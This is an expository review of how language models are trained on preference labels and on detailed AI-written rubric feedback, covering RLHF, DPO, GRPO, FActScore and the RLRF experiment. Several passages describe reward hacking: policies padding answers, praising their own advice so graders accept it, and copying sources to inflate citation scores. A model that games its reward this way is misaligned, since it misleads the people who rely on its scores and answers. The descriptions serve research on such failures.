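# Reinforcement learning from fine-grained AI and self-generated feedback: the evidence on factuality and mathematical reasoning

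## Preference labels and what they leave out

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This alone does not make the model follow instructions or keep to the facts, so developers train it again on judgments of its answers. These judgments have usually been preference labels, which record that someone preferred one answer to another but not why. From about 2022, researchers began to try more detailed judgments, in which an AI model checks an answer against stated criteria such as "every factual claim is supported". In some versions, the model being trained writes the feedback on its own work. Researchers hope that a model will improve more if the feedback identifies what was wrong, especially in factual writing and mathematics, where an answer can read well and still be false.

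### How preference training works

The usual way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team used these to train a starting model with ordinary supervised learning. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference label. The team trained a reward model on these labels, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single overall score.

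The ranking loss connects the pairs to the scores. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer $y_+$ to answer $y_-$ depends only on the gap between the two scores. For a prompt $x$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap into a probability: a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training widens the gap in favor of the answer that people chose. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning until another answer to the same prompt stands beside it.

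In the last step reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. When the policy's answers differ too much from those, it can raise its score without writing better answers, a failure called reward hacking.

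Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best policy under the penalized objective has a known mathematical form, so they could express the reward through the policy's own probabilities and substitute it into the ranking loss. The result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right).$$

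Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps an explicit reward and works on groups instead of pairs. The policy writes $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

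$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Answers that score above their group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose 16 of 64 answers to a problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, while the older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate one.

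The reward in that example is an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Outcome rewards became prominent in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with GRPO and automatic rules, then brought back preference rewards in a later stage for helpfulness and safety. Another survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that PPO and GRPO were the most common algorithms for outcome rewards. None of these formulas depends on where the judgment comes from. A human choice, an automatic check of a number or a grader's total over ten criteria can all supply $r$ or decide which answer counts as $y_+$.

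### Two complaints

In *Reinforcement Learning from Reflective Feedback (RLRF)*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in which a model uses detailed feedback to revise its answers, and justified it with two criticisms of RLHF.

An overall preference label does not record the reason for the choice. A person who compares two biographies may choose the better organized one or the one with fewer errors, and the label looks the same either way. InstructGPT offers some evidence that this matters. Pairs of trained contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so roughly one label in four could have been different if another person had made the choice. Some of that disagreement is surely noise between answers of nearly equal quality, and the figure alone cannot separate noise from a difference in standards. But standards did differ within the project, since Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness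 first in the training labels and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Their contractors also recorded specific faults in the models' outputs, such as invented facts or a missed instruction, but the ranking loss does not use those records.

The other complaint concerns exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces, and the usual way to vary those answers is to adjust the randomness with which each token is sampled. Random variation rarely turns a poor answer into a much better one. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no correct answer; at once in a thousand, the chance is 94%. With outcome rewards, every answer in such a group scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*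 (2025) describes this as a critical challenge for current methods and notes that one of them, DAPO, discards prompts on which every attempt failed. That saves computation but drops exactly the problems that the policy has yet to learn. Written feedback might help where a score cannot, because a comment such as "the discount applies before tax" indicates how to correct the answer.

Both complaints reflected a broader suspicion, common in 2023, that alignment training mostly changes style. Lee and colleagues cite two papers from that year. Zhou and colleagues argued that such training mainly teaches a model which formats and manners suit a conversation with users. Lin and colleagues compared models before and after alignment and found that token probabilities shifted mostly on stylistic words. The general claim was too strong even then, because InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time,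 compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied. The claim became harder to defend after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of R1, acquired long chains of reasoning from automatic rewards without any human demonstrations. A narrower worry remains, that preference labels reward whatever the judge notices first.

### The forerunners, 2022–2023

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests well without human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles. The model answered a provocative prompt, then repeatedly criticized and rewrote its answer, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The team trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning phase, a model read two answers together with a principle and chose the better one. These choices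 replaced human labels for harmlessness, but the team still used human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human feedback. However, the reward model still received only the choice between two answers, without the principle used to make it.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used no training. One model wrote an answer, then commented on it and revised it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised answers scored about 20 points higher on average than the first attempts. Specific comments helped more than generic ones, though how much more depended on the task. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones. For speeding up code, the scores were 27.5 and 26.0.

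Mathematics was the exception, with a gain of zero for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The feedback explains why, as ChatGPT said that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points. The models could evidently fix some of their mistakes once they knew of them, but they could not find them on their own.

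*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an aspect-based evaluation method, replaced the single overall score with separate scores for skills such as logical correctness, factuality, completeness and conciseness. For each prompt, GPT-4 picked the three most important of twelve skills, and a grader (GPT-4 or a person) scored the response on each from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of the levels. *FLASK* was a tool for evaluation, but such scores can also serve as rewards.

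These results come from models that have long been superseded. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how rubrics (explicit sets of criteria) later moved from evaluation into the reward itself during 2025 and 2026, and how the newest systems generate and revise their own.

### Fineness, authorship and the reference

Fine-grained AI feedback can differ from human preferences in three respects, though the two are often contrasted as if they differed in only one. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot show which one produced the gain.

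Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment by how fine their criteria are: holistic (one overall verdict), analytic (a score for each of several dimensions) and atomic (a yes or no on each small requirement). A grader can apply any of these to the whole answer or to each step of a solution. Feedback on the steps as well as the final answer is called process feedback.

Feedback may come from a person, a separate AI model or the policy itself, and how fine-grained it is does not depend on who writes it. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, which is about as fine-grained as feedback gets, whereas the AI labels in *Constitutional AI* were coarse. When a stronger model comments on a weaker one's work, the comments also transfer some of its knowledge, so an improvement may come more from the stronger model than from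 the criteria.

Graders differ in whether they see a reference, such as a worked solution or an encyclopedia article. A mathematics grader can compare the answer with a worked solution if it has one, but otherwise it has to solve the problem itself. Self-Refine failed in the second case.

*FLASK* contains an early measurement of the separate effects of reference answers and finer scoring criteria. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores on 200 prompts, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. When GPT-4 had a reference answer and gave a single overall score, the correlation was 0.641. Scoring by skill raised it to 0.680. Removing the reference from the skill-by-skill grading lowered it to 0.516, while removing the written score levels lowered it only to 0.646. The drop from removing the reference was about four times as large as the gain from scoring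 by skill.

The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much a reference answer helps the grader. The human scorers saw the same reference answers, so a grader without one was bound to agree with them less. The comparison also measures agreement with people, not the effect of training a model on the scores. Even so, it is reason enough to check whether the grader had access to the answer in any reported success for detailed feedback.

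### Measuring factuality and arithmetic

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built the measure on which much of the work on factuality relies. It splits an answer $y$ into a list $\mathcal{A}_y$ of atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}\big[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}\big].$$

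A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. It measures factual precision, the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies, because their claims are mostly plainly true or false, and used Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT's biographies held about 35 facts each and scored 58.3%. People did the first round of checking at about $4 per biography, and an automatic version then estimated a model's score to within two percentage points. Later work has kept the design. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the same two steps and assumptions, including that every fact counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong middle initial.

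Precision does not measure what an answer omits, so a model can score higher without knowing more by declining hard prompts or writing only safe claims. In every system that Min and colleagues tested, claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, so simply stopping sooner would also raise the score. This flaw is tolerable when precision is used for evaluation but serious when it is used as a reward. VeriScore, a 2024 successor, extracts only verifiable claims, looks for evidence through web search, and gives credit for the number of supported claims as well as their share. These changes extend the method beyond biographies and remove most of the advantage of saying very little.

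The early mathematics experiments mostly use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. A typical problem would be to work out how much a baker takes in if she sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 a loaf. The model writes out its reasoning, a program extracts the final number, and the answer counts as correct if that number is 54. The reasoning does not affect the score, so a muddled solution that happens to reach 54 scores the same as a clean one.

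GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement. GPT-4 solved 92.9% of the problems in the 2023 tests by Madaan and colleagues, and a model with only 7 billion parameters reached 88.2% in *DeepSeekMath* a year later. A gain of several points on GSM8K is therefore informative about small or older models but almost uninformative about current ones.

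## How detailed criteria become a training signal

A preference label can be used for training directly because it records which answer should become more likely. With a list of criteria, developers have to obtain the criteria, have a grader apply them to each answer, and combine the verdicts before they can train the policy on the result. Most methods combine the verdicts into a single number, which loses much of the detail.

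### Obtaining the criteria

The simplest option is a fixed list of criteria that applies to every prompt, like the twelve skills in *FLASK*. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a list for a model that rewrites search queries at the investment company Vanguard. Specialists graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Four points recurred in their explanations, including whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the original query, and the team used these as its criteria.

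A fixed list of criteria cannot specify what the right answer to a particular question should contain, so many recent projects use a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for using the correct formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.

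The model that wrote the rubric took the figure of 150 from a reference answer it was given. A grader using this rubric needs no separate reference because the rubric already contains the answer. A paper that reports grading without a reference may therefore still have used one to write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics written without reference answers produced weaker policies.

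People can also write the rubrics, but this costs more. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) collected human-written rubrics that averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert questions in science and mathematics.

For factual writing, each claim in an answer can become a criterion of the form "evidence supports this claim," so the criteria differ from one answer to the next. If all the criteria have equal weight, the share that the answer meets is its factual precision. For reasoning tasks, the criteria can apply to the steps of a solution. Chen and colleagues trace the interest in such criteria to "spurious reasoning," in which a model reaches the correct answer through faulty logic.

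### Grading the answers

Gunjal et al. and Rezaei et al. ask the grader for a yes or no on each criterion. Other teams allow partial credit, usually with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1). Partial credit separates answers that would otherwise tie, but it also adds a boundary between scores on which graders can disagree.

Even yes-or-no grading is imperfect. Rezaei and colleagues compared several grader models with human verdicts, using a measure (AUC) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graders averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones. The team chose GPT-4.1-mini partly for its price, which matters a great deal at this step. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt, so a rubric of seven or eight criteria requires about 120 verdicts each time the policy trains on that prompt. A separate call for each verdict gives the grader one narrow question at a time, but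 a single call for the whole rubric is much cheaper. The 2026 paper *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* describes a compromise, with at most four criteria in each call.

Some criteria do not need a model's judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and they separate the criteria that a program can check from those that it cannot. When a criterion requires a particular time or number, a language model finds the value in the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, since it might copy that value instead of reading the answer. For the remaining criteria, a judge sees a written reference but not the image, because a judge that saw the image could work out the answer itself and then credit the model being trained for something that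 model never wrote.

### Combining the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two ways to turn the verdicts into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a formula combines them. Suppose that criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, which is positive for a desired feature and negative for a fault, and that $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds the feature or fault in the answer and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

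$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The reward's numerator is the sum of the weights of the desired features that are present and the absolute weights of the faults that are absent. Dividing by the sum of all absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

If the rubric has only one criterion, "the final answer is correct," with a weight of 1, the formula reduces to $R = g_1$, the outcome reward from the previous section. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Yu and colleagues point out that training on final answers is therefore a special case of training on a rubric.

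In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, with criteria labelled in words such as "essential" or "optional", and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the grader can take account of how the criteria interact. For example, it might treat a good explanation as worthless when the conclusion is dangerous. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way. The drawback is that a single rating doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

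*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for keeping the verdicts on each criterion separate. When a judge compares two answers on the whole rubric, their difference on one criterion, such as originality, affects the choice only in proportion to its weight, and differences on the other criteria can outweigh it. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the paper estimates that the signal about each one is diluted to the order of $1/K^2$. The argument is about how much a learner can find out about one criterion, not whether the overall verdict is right.

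### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "How can you test whether a reaction gives off carbon dioxide?" The usual school test is to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns cloudy as calcium carbonate forms. The rubric gives 5 points for naming limewater, 3 for explaining the cloudiness and 2 for describing how to bubble the gas. A weight of −4 penalizes the claim that only carbon dioxide has this effect, which is false because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater cloudy. The absolute weights add up to 14.

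The policy writes four answers, whose mean reward is 0.75. The last column shows each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus that mean. The GRPO formula also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step omitted here and in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

| Answer | Names limewater (5) | Explains cloudiness (3) | Describes bubbling (2) | Makes the false claim (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
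|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | −0.11 |
| B | no | yes | yes | no | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | −0.11 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | 14/14 = 1.00 | +0.25 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 | −0.04 |

Answers A and B receive the same reward for different faults. A lacks an explanation and a procedure, while B lacks the name of the test. The grader recorded this difference, but the policy receives only −0.11 in both cases. GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, as Bansal and colleagues note, so the update makes A's correct sentence about limewater less likely along with the rest of the answer.

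Answer D scores higher than A or B even though it contains a false claim and they do not. Its advantage is slightly negative only because C is in the group. Without C, the mean would fall to 0.67 and D's advantage would be about +0.05, so training would make the false claim more likely. A larger penalty would fix this example, but someone would have to choose a suitable penalty for every rubric.

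Rezaei and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which subtracts the penalty from the points earned and divides by the positive weights alone. The four rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6. Standard GRPO would make the same update with either formula, even though this one looks harsher on D. For any one prompt, the new rewards are the old ones shifted and stretched. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch.

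### When points for one criterion make up for another

D can still score well despite its false claim because a sum lets points from some criteria make up for failures on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this weakness in medical advice. The researchers first edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted-sum reward changed. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Naming an extra concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

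They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on such a reward. Its score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and often buried the key decision. An AI judge produced both sets of scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but judges from two model families also preferred the original model's medical answers when they saw no rubric.

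One test kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, and counted a group only when all its criteria were met. This recovered a third of the loss. Scoring the whole list with a single rating recovered nearly 40%. The paper's full method also gives each group a description of a failure that voids it, and it scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. That is much better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model, so the weighted sum cannot account for the whole loss.

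The limewater example shows the effect of grouping. If we group "names limewater" with "avoids the false claim" (9 points together) and group the other two criteria (5 points together), A still scores 9/14, but B and D each fall to 5/14. The mean is now 0.59, so A's advantage becomes slightly positive (+0.05) and D's drops to −0.23.

Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. This brings back a weakness of outcome rewards, since GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt if every answer in the group fails an essential criterion.

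*From Structure to Validity* (2026) studied evaluation, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed and varying only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent improvement. This is compatible with the results above, because in evaluation the answers already exist, whereas a policy in training changes its answers to suit the formula. A weakness in the formula that affects few ordinary answers can affect most of the policy's answers once the policy has learned to exploit it.

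Weights can also mislead when graders return continuous scores, which developers often derive from the probability that the grader assigns to a verdict such as "yes." The grader's scores for met and unmet cases may differ widely on one criterion and only slightly on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that two equally weighted criteria then contribute unequal gains, even if the grader is right about both.

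### Training on the score

The simplest way to use the scores is to keep the best answers and train the policy to imitate them. In the example, that means keeping answer C. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) began this way when training DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. GPT-5 wrote the training answers, and the team kept about 16,000 that followed the required format and, for short questions, matched the known answer. This filtering is stable and takes little compute, but the policy never learns what was wrong with the discarded answers.

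For DPO, the four limewater answers give five preference pairs: C over each of the others, D over A, and D over B. A and B tie, so they form no pair. The DPO loss depends on which answer is better, not on how much better it is, so it treats D's small lead over A the same as C's large one. Gunjal and colleagues mention several projects that used rubrics to prepare such preference data, mostly for safety, instruction following and creative writing.

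GRPO uses the score directly, so the size of the differences matters. The clearest mechanical advantage of detailed criteria over an outcome reward is that ten criteria seldom give every answer in a group the same total. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on search queries, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in score under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under their combined reward. That reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, so the rubric accounts for only part of the increase. Variation also helps only if it tracks quality, since random scores would vary too.

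### Revision as a second channel

The policy can also use written feedback to revise its answer. The grader might write about answer A: "You name the right test but do not explain the cloudiness or describe the procedure." The policy reads its answer and this comment, then writes a new version. Developers then train it to produce the revision from the original prompt alone, so that next time it may write the better answer straight away. *Constitutional AI* used this method. It addresses both complaints about preference labels: the missing reason and the limits of random sampling.

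Revisions also suit DPO, with the new version as the preferred answer and the old one as the rejected answer. If the policy changes only the last sentence, the probabilities of the identical text before it cancel in the DPO loss, so the update acts on the last sentence alone. Training on A's score would change the probability of the whole answer.

However, a revision is only as good as the comment it follows, which is why *Self-Refine* barely helped in mathematics. Developers can have the grader score both versions and discard revisions that don't score higher, although a grader that missed an error the first time may well miss it again.

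A newer technique, on-policy self-distillation, does not use a written revision. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) explains that one copy of the model is given extra information, such as a reference solution, feedback or a rubric, while the policy being trained gets only the prompt. The policy writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the better-informed copy. In principle, this gives the policy guidance on every word. The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are discouraging so far. With the rubric as the extra information, the average over seven benchmarks fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 for Qwen3-8B, whereas ordinary rubric rewards raised it by more than 6 points for both models. The comparison is not quite even, because the self-distillation runs were allowed to generate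 less text.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on GRPO. The policy may also develop behaviors that nobody anticipated. Rezaei and colleagues cite the example of self-praise, in which a policy writes that its advice is highly relevant and the grader accepts the claim.

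OnlineRubrics adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model (either the starting model or a recent version of the policy) each generate eight answers to the prompt. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences the rubric doesn't yet cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After o3-mini merges duplicates, OnlineRubrics adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones, and the grader scores the policy's answers on the enlarged rubric.

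Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over all the relevant criteria, the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of those missing from the rubric. Adding missing criteria therefore tightens the bound, provided they belong in the true reward. One of the paper's own examples shows how this condition can fail. For a question about carbon dioxide, it gives "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that the existing rubric did not reward, but this is the same false claim for which answer D lost four points. A model that compares two answers can detect an extra statement in one of them without being able to determine whether it is true.

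The team tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using evaluation rubrics that contained only human-written criteria. The score on general prompts rose from 61.0 with the fixed rubric to 63.2. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correcting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.9% to 80.5%, which is too small a change to show a benefit for arithmetic.

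*DR Tulu* grounds its changing rubrics in outside evidence. Shao and colleagues start each rubric from web search results. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and the documents the policy found, then writes new criteria for useful discoveries and for bad behaviors, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system drops any new criterion on which all answers score the same and, from the rest, keeps those with the most varied scores. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

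Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps, the policy gained 13 points on a test of scientific literature questions, almost as much as with the GPT models. On the three other benchmarks, it gained 0.1 to 1.6 points. These results are weak evidence that a model can write its own rubrics for factual work in general, because the literature test gives weight to citations and part of the training rewarded citations separately.

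A mistaken criterion can separate answers as sharply as a sound one, so separation alone is a weak basis for choosing criteria. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to guard against this while letting the policy write its own criteria. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers and then four sets of criteria based on them. A frozen copy of the starting model removes criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported by the prompt. A separate frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the rest. The policy earns a reward for its criteria when they pass the check, separate the answers, and rank the answers much as the other sets do. Agreement between sets is weak protection, though, because the same model wrote them all and may repeat a mistake across them.

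In that paper, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3 across five medical, writing and science benchmarks before training and 52.9 after training with fixed rubrics. Letting a separate, untrained model update the rubrics raised the average only to 53.2, while *EvoRubric* reached 56.3. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the corresponding averages were 54.5, 59.1, 59.1 and 61.1. Changing the rubrics therefore added very little unless the model also learned to write better criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, did the final scoring. None of the five benchmarks tests mathematics.

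Several other designs from 2026 train the rubric generator. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system despite the name, updates it alongside the policy within each training step. One reason is that criteria can be so strict early in training that every answer fails them and the scores are uniformly low. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the policy and the rubric generator according to how informative the current rewards are. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* has the policy answer each prompt both with and without seeing the rubric. The system compares the results to estimate which criteria the policy can meet unaided and which it can meet only when it sees them, then adjusts the rubric accordingly.

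## A complete training experiment: reinforcement learning from reflective feedback

In March 2024, Lee and colleagues at LG AI Research, a laboratory of the Korean company LG, published reinforcement learning from reflective feedback (RLRF), which combines criteria, written comments, revision and DPO to address the two complaints about preference labels. Two months earlier, in a post on the laboratory's blog, team member Jang (2024) had reviewed experiments with fine-grained feedback and predicted that such feedback would improve models in more specific respects.

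RLRF's scores are now outdated, and they were modest even at the time. Its model solved only about half of GSM8K, far less than the smaller *DeepSeekMath* model of the same year. But few papers argue for detailed feedback so plainly, and this one includes enough information to check how well its results support that argument.

### One model as policy and grader

Lee and colleagues started from Llama-2-13b-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned for conversation. They trained it further on about 100,000 instruction-following examples and 47,000 grading examples. For the grading examples, Llama-2-13b-chat wrote the answers and GPT-4 wrote the feedback. GPT-4 also wrote improved versions of 23,000 of these answers, which taught the model to revise an answer using feedback.

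The team used one copy of the resulting model as the initial policy, $M_0$, which they trained further, and kept a second copy frozen as the grader. The team also trained a separate reward model, mostly on 550,000 preference pairs from public datasets.

The grader's rubric has eight aspects: factuality, logical correctness, metacognition (whether the answer admits uncertainty), insightfulness, completeness, comprehension of the request, readability and harmlessness. Each aspect is scored 1 for success, 0 for a moderate answer or −1 for failure. For logical correctness, a 1 requires a "logically flawless" answer, a 0 allows minor errors that a small edit could fix, and a −1 means the answer needs substantial revision. Many earlier graders used five- or ten-point scales, but Lee and colleagues chose three levels because they wanted to know whether an answer met a standard.

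For a general prompt, the grader picks the three most relevant aspects, as in *FLASK*, then comments on and scores each one. For mathematics, it grades only logical correctness and receives a human solution as a reference. For biographies, it grades only factuality, and the reference is the abstract of the person's Wikipedia article.

The rubric had a single criterion on the two tasks where the team most wanted to show a gain in ability. The feedback on those tasks was more detailed than a preference label because it included a written comment, not because it split the judgment into parts.

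### From thirty candidates to a training pair

For each prompt, the policy writes 10 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The grader writes a comment on that answer. The policy then reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes 20 revisions. The grader and the reward model score all 30 answers.

A candidate is positive if the grader gave it a 1 on every rated aspect, and negative otherwise. Good organization therefore cannot make up for a false statement, although it can in a weighted sum. The positives with the highest rewards become the preferred answers for DPO, and each is paired with a randomly chosen negative as the rejected answer. Prompts with no positive candidate are excluded.

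Training used 60,000 prompts from ShareGPT (a collection of conversations with ChatGPT), 10,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH (a harder set of competition problems), and 10,000 requests for a biography. One round of DPO turned $M_0$ into $M_1$, and a second round, with fresh answers and revisions from $M_1$, produced $M_2$. If a round used every prompt, it required 2.4 million candidates. Lee and colleagues say they stopped at 30 candidates per prompt and two rounds because of the computation this step required.

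Revision might still be worthwhile on problems that the policy rarely solves by random sampling. If a good comment raises the success rate to 30%, twenty revisions have a more than 99.9% chance of including a correct answer, which lets the problem yield a training pair instead of dropping out.

Pairing an answer with its own revision could also concentrate DPO training on the part that changed, but RLRF draws the rejected answer at random, so the two answers may differ in almost every sentence. The grader's comment affects the policy only through the revisions it prompts.

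### The main results

Lee and colleagues tested the models on biographies of 200 people not in the training set, on GSM8K, and on Just-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to score answers to 1,000 varied instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Their baseline used only the reward model, with no grader or revisions, and treated the answer with the highest reward as preferable to a random one. They also tried rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate the positive answers without using the negative ones.

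| Model | FActScore | GSM8K (% correct) | Just-Eval, overall | Just-Eval, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat, untuned | 65.30 | 43.14 | 4.45 | 2.38 |
| Initial policy $M_0$ | 70.79 | 41.77 | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| RLRF, rejection sampling | 72.20 | 47.84 | 4.65 | 3.44 |
| RLRF, DPO | 78.50 | 47.92 | 4.66 | 3.88 |
| RLRF, rejection sampling then DPO | 76.30 | 51.02 | 4.64 | 3.75 |
| RLRF, two rounds of DPO | 79.30 | 49.66 | 4.63 | 4.06 |
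| Reward model only, rejection sampling | 69.10 | 39.27 | 4.63 | 3.19 |
| Reward model only, DPO | 70.79 | 41.09 | 4.62 | 3.44 |

Two rounds of DPO under RLRF raised $M_0$'s FActScore by 8.5 points and its GSM8K accuracy by 7.9 points. A baseline trained on the reward model alone scored 70.79 and 41.09, about the same as $M_0$. Because the baseline had only one round of training, it is fairer to compare it with RLRF after one round of DPO, which scored 7.7 points higher than the baseline on FActScore and 6.8 points higher on GSM8K.

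The size of the gains also depends on the starting point. Compared with the untuned chat model, the final model scored 14.0 points higher on FActScore and 6.5 points higher on GSM8K. About 40% of the FActScore gain came before any reinforcement learning, from supervised training that included GPT-4's revisions. That training slightly lowered the GSM8K score, so the later rise looks a little larger than it would if measured from the chat model.

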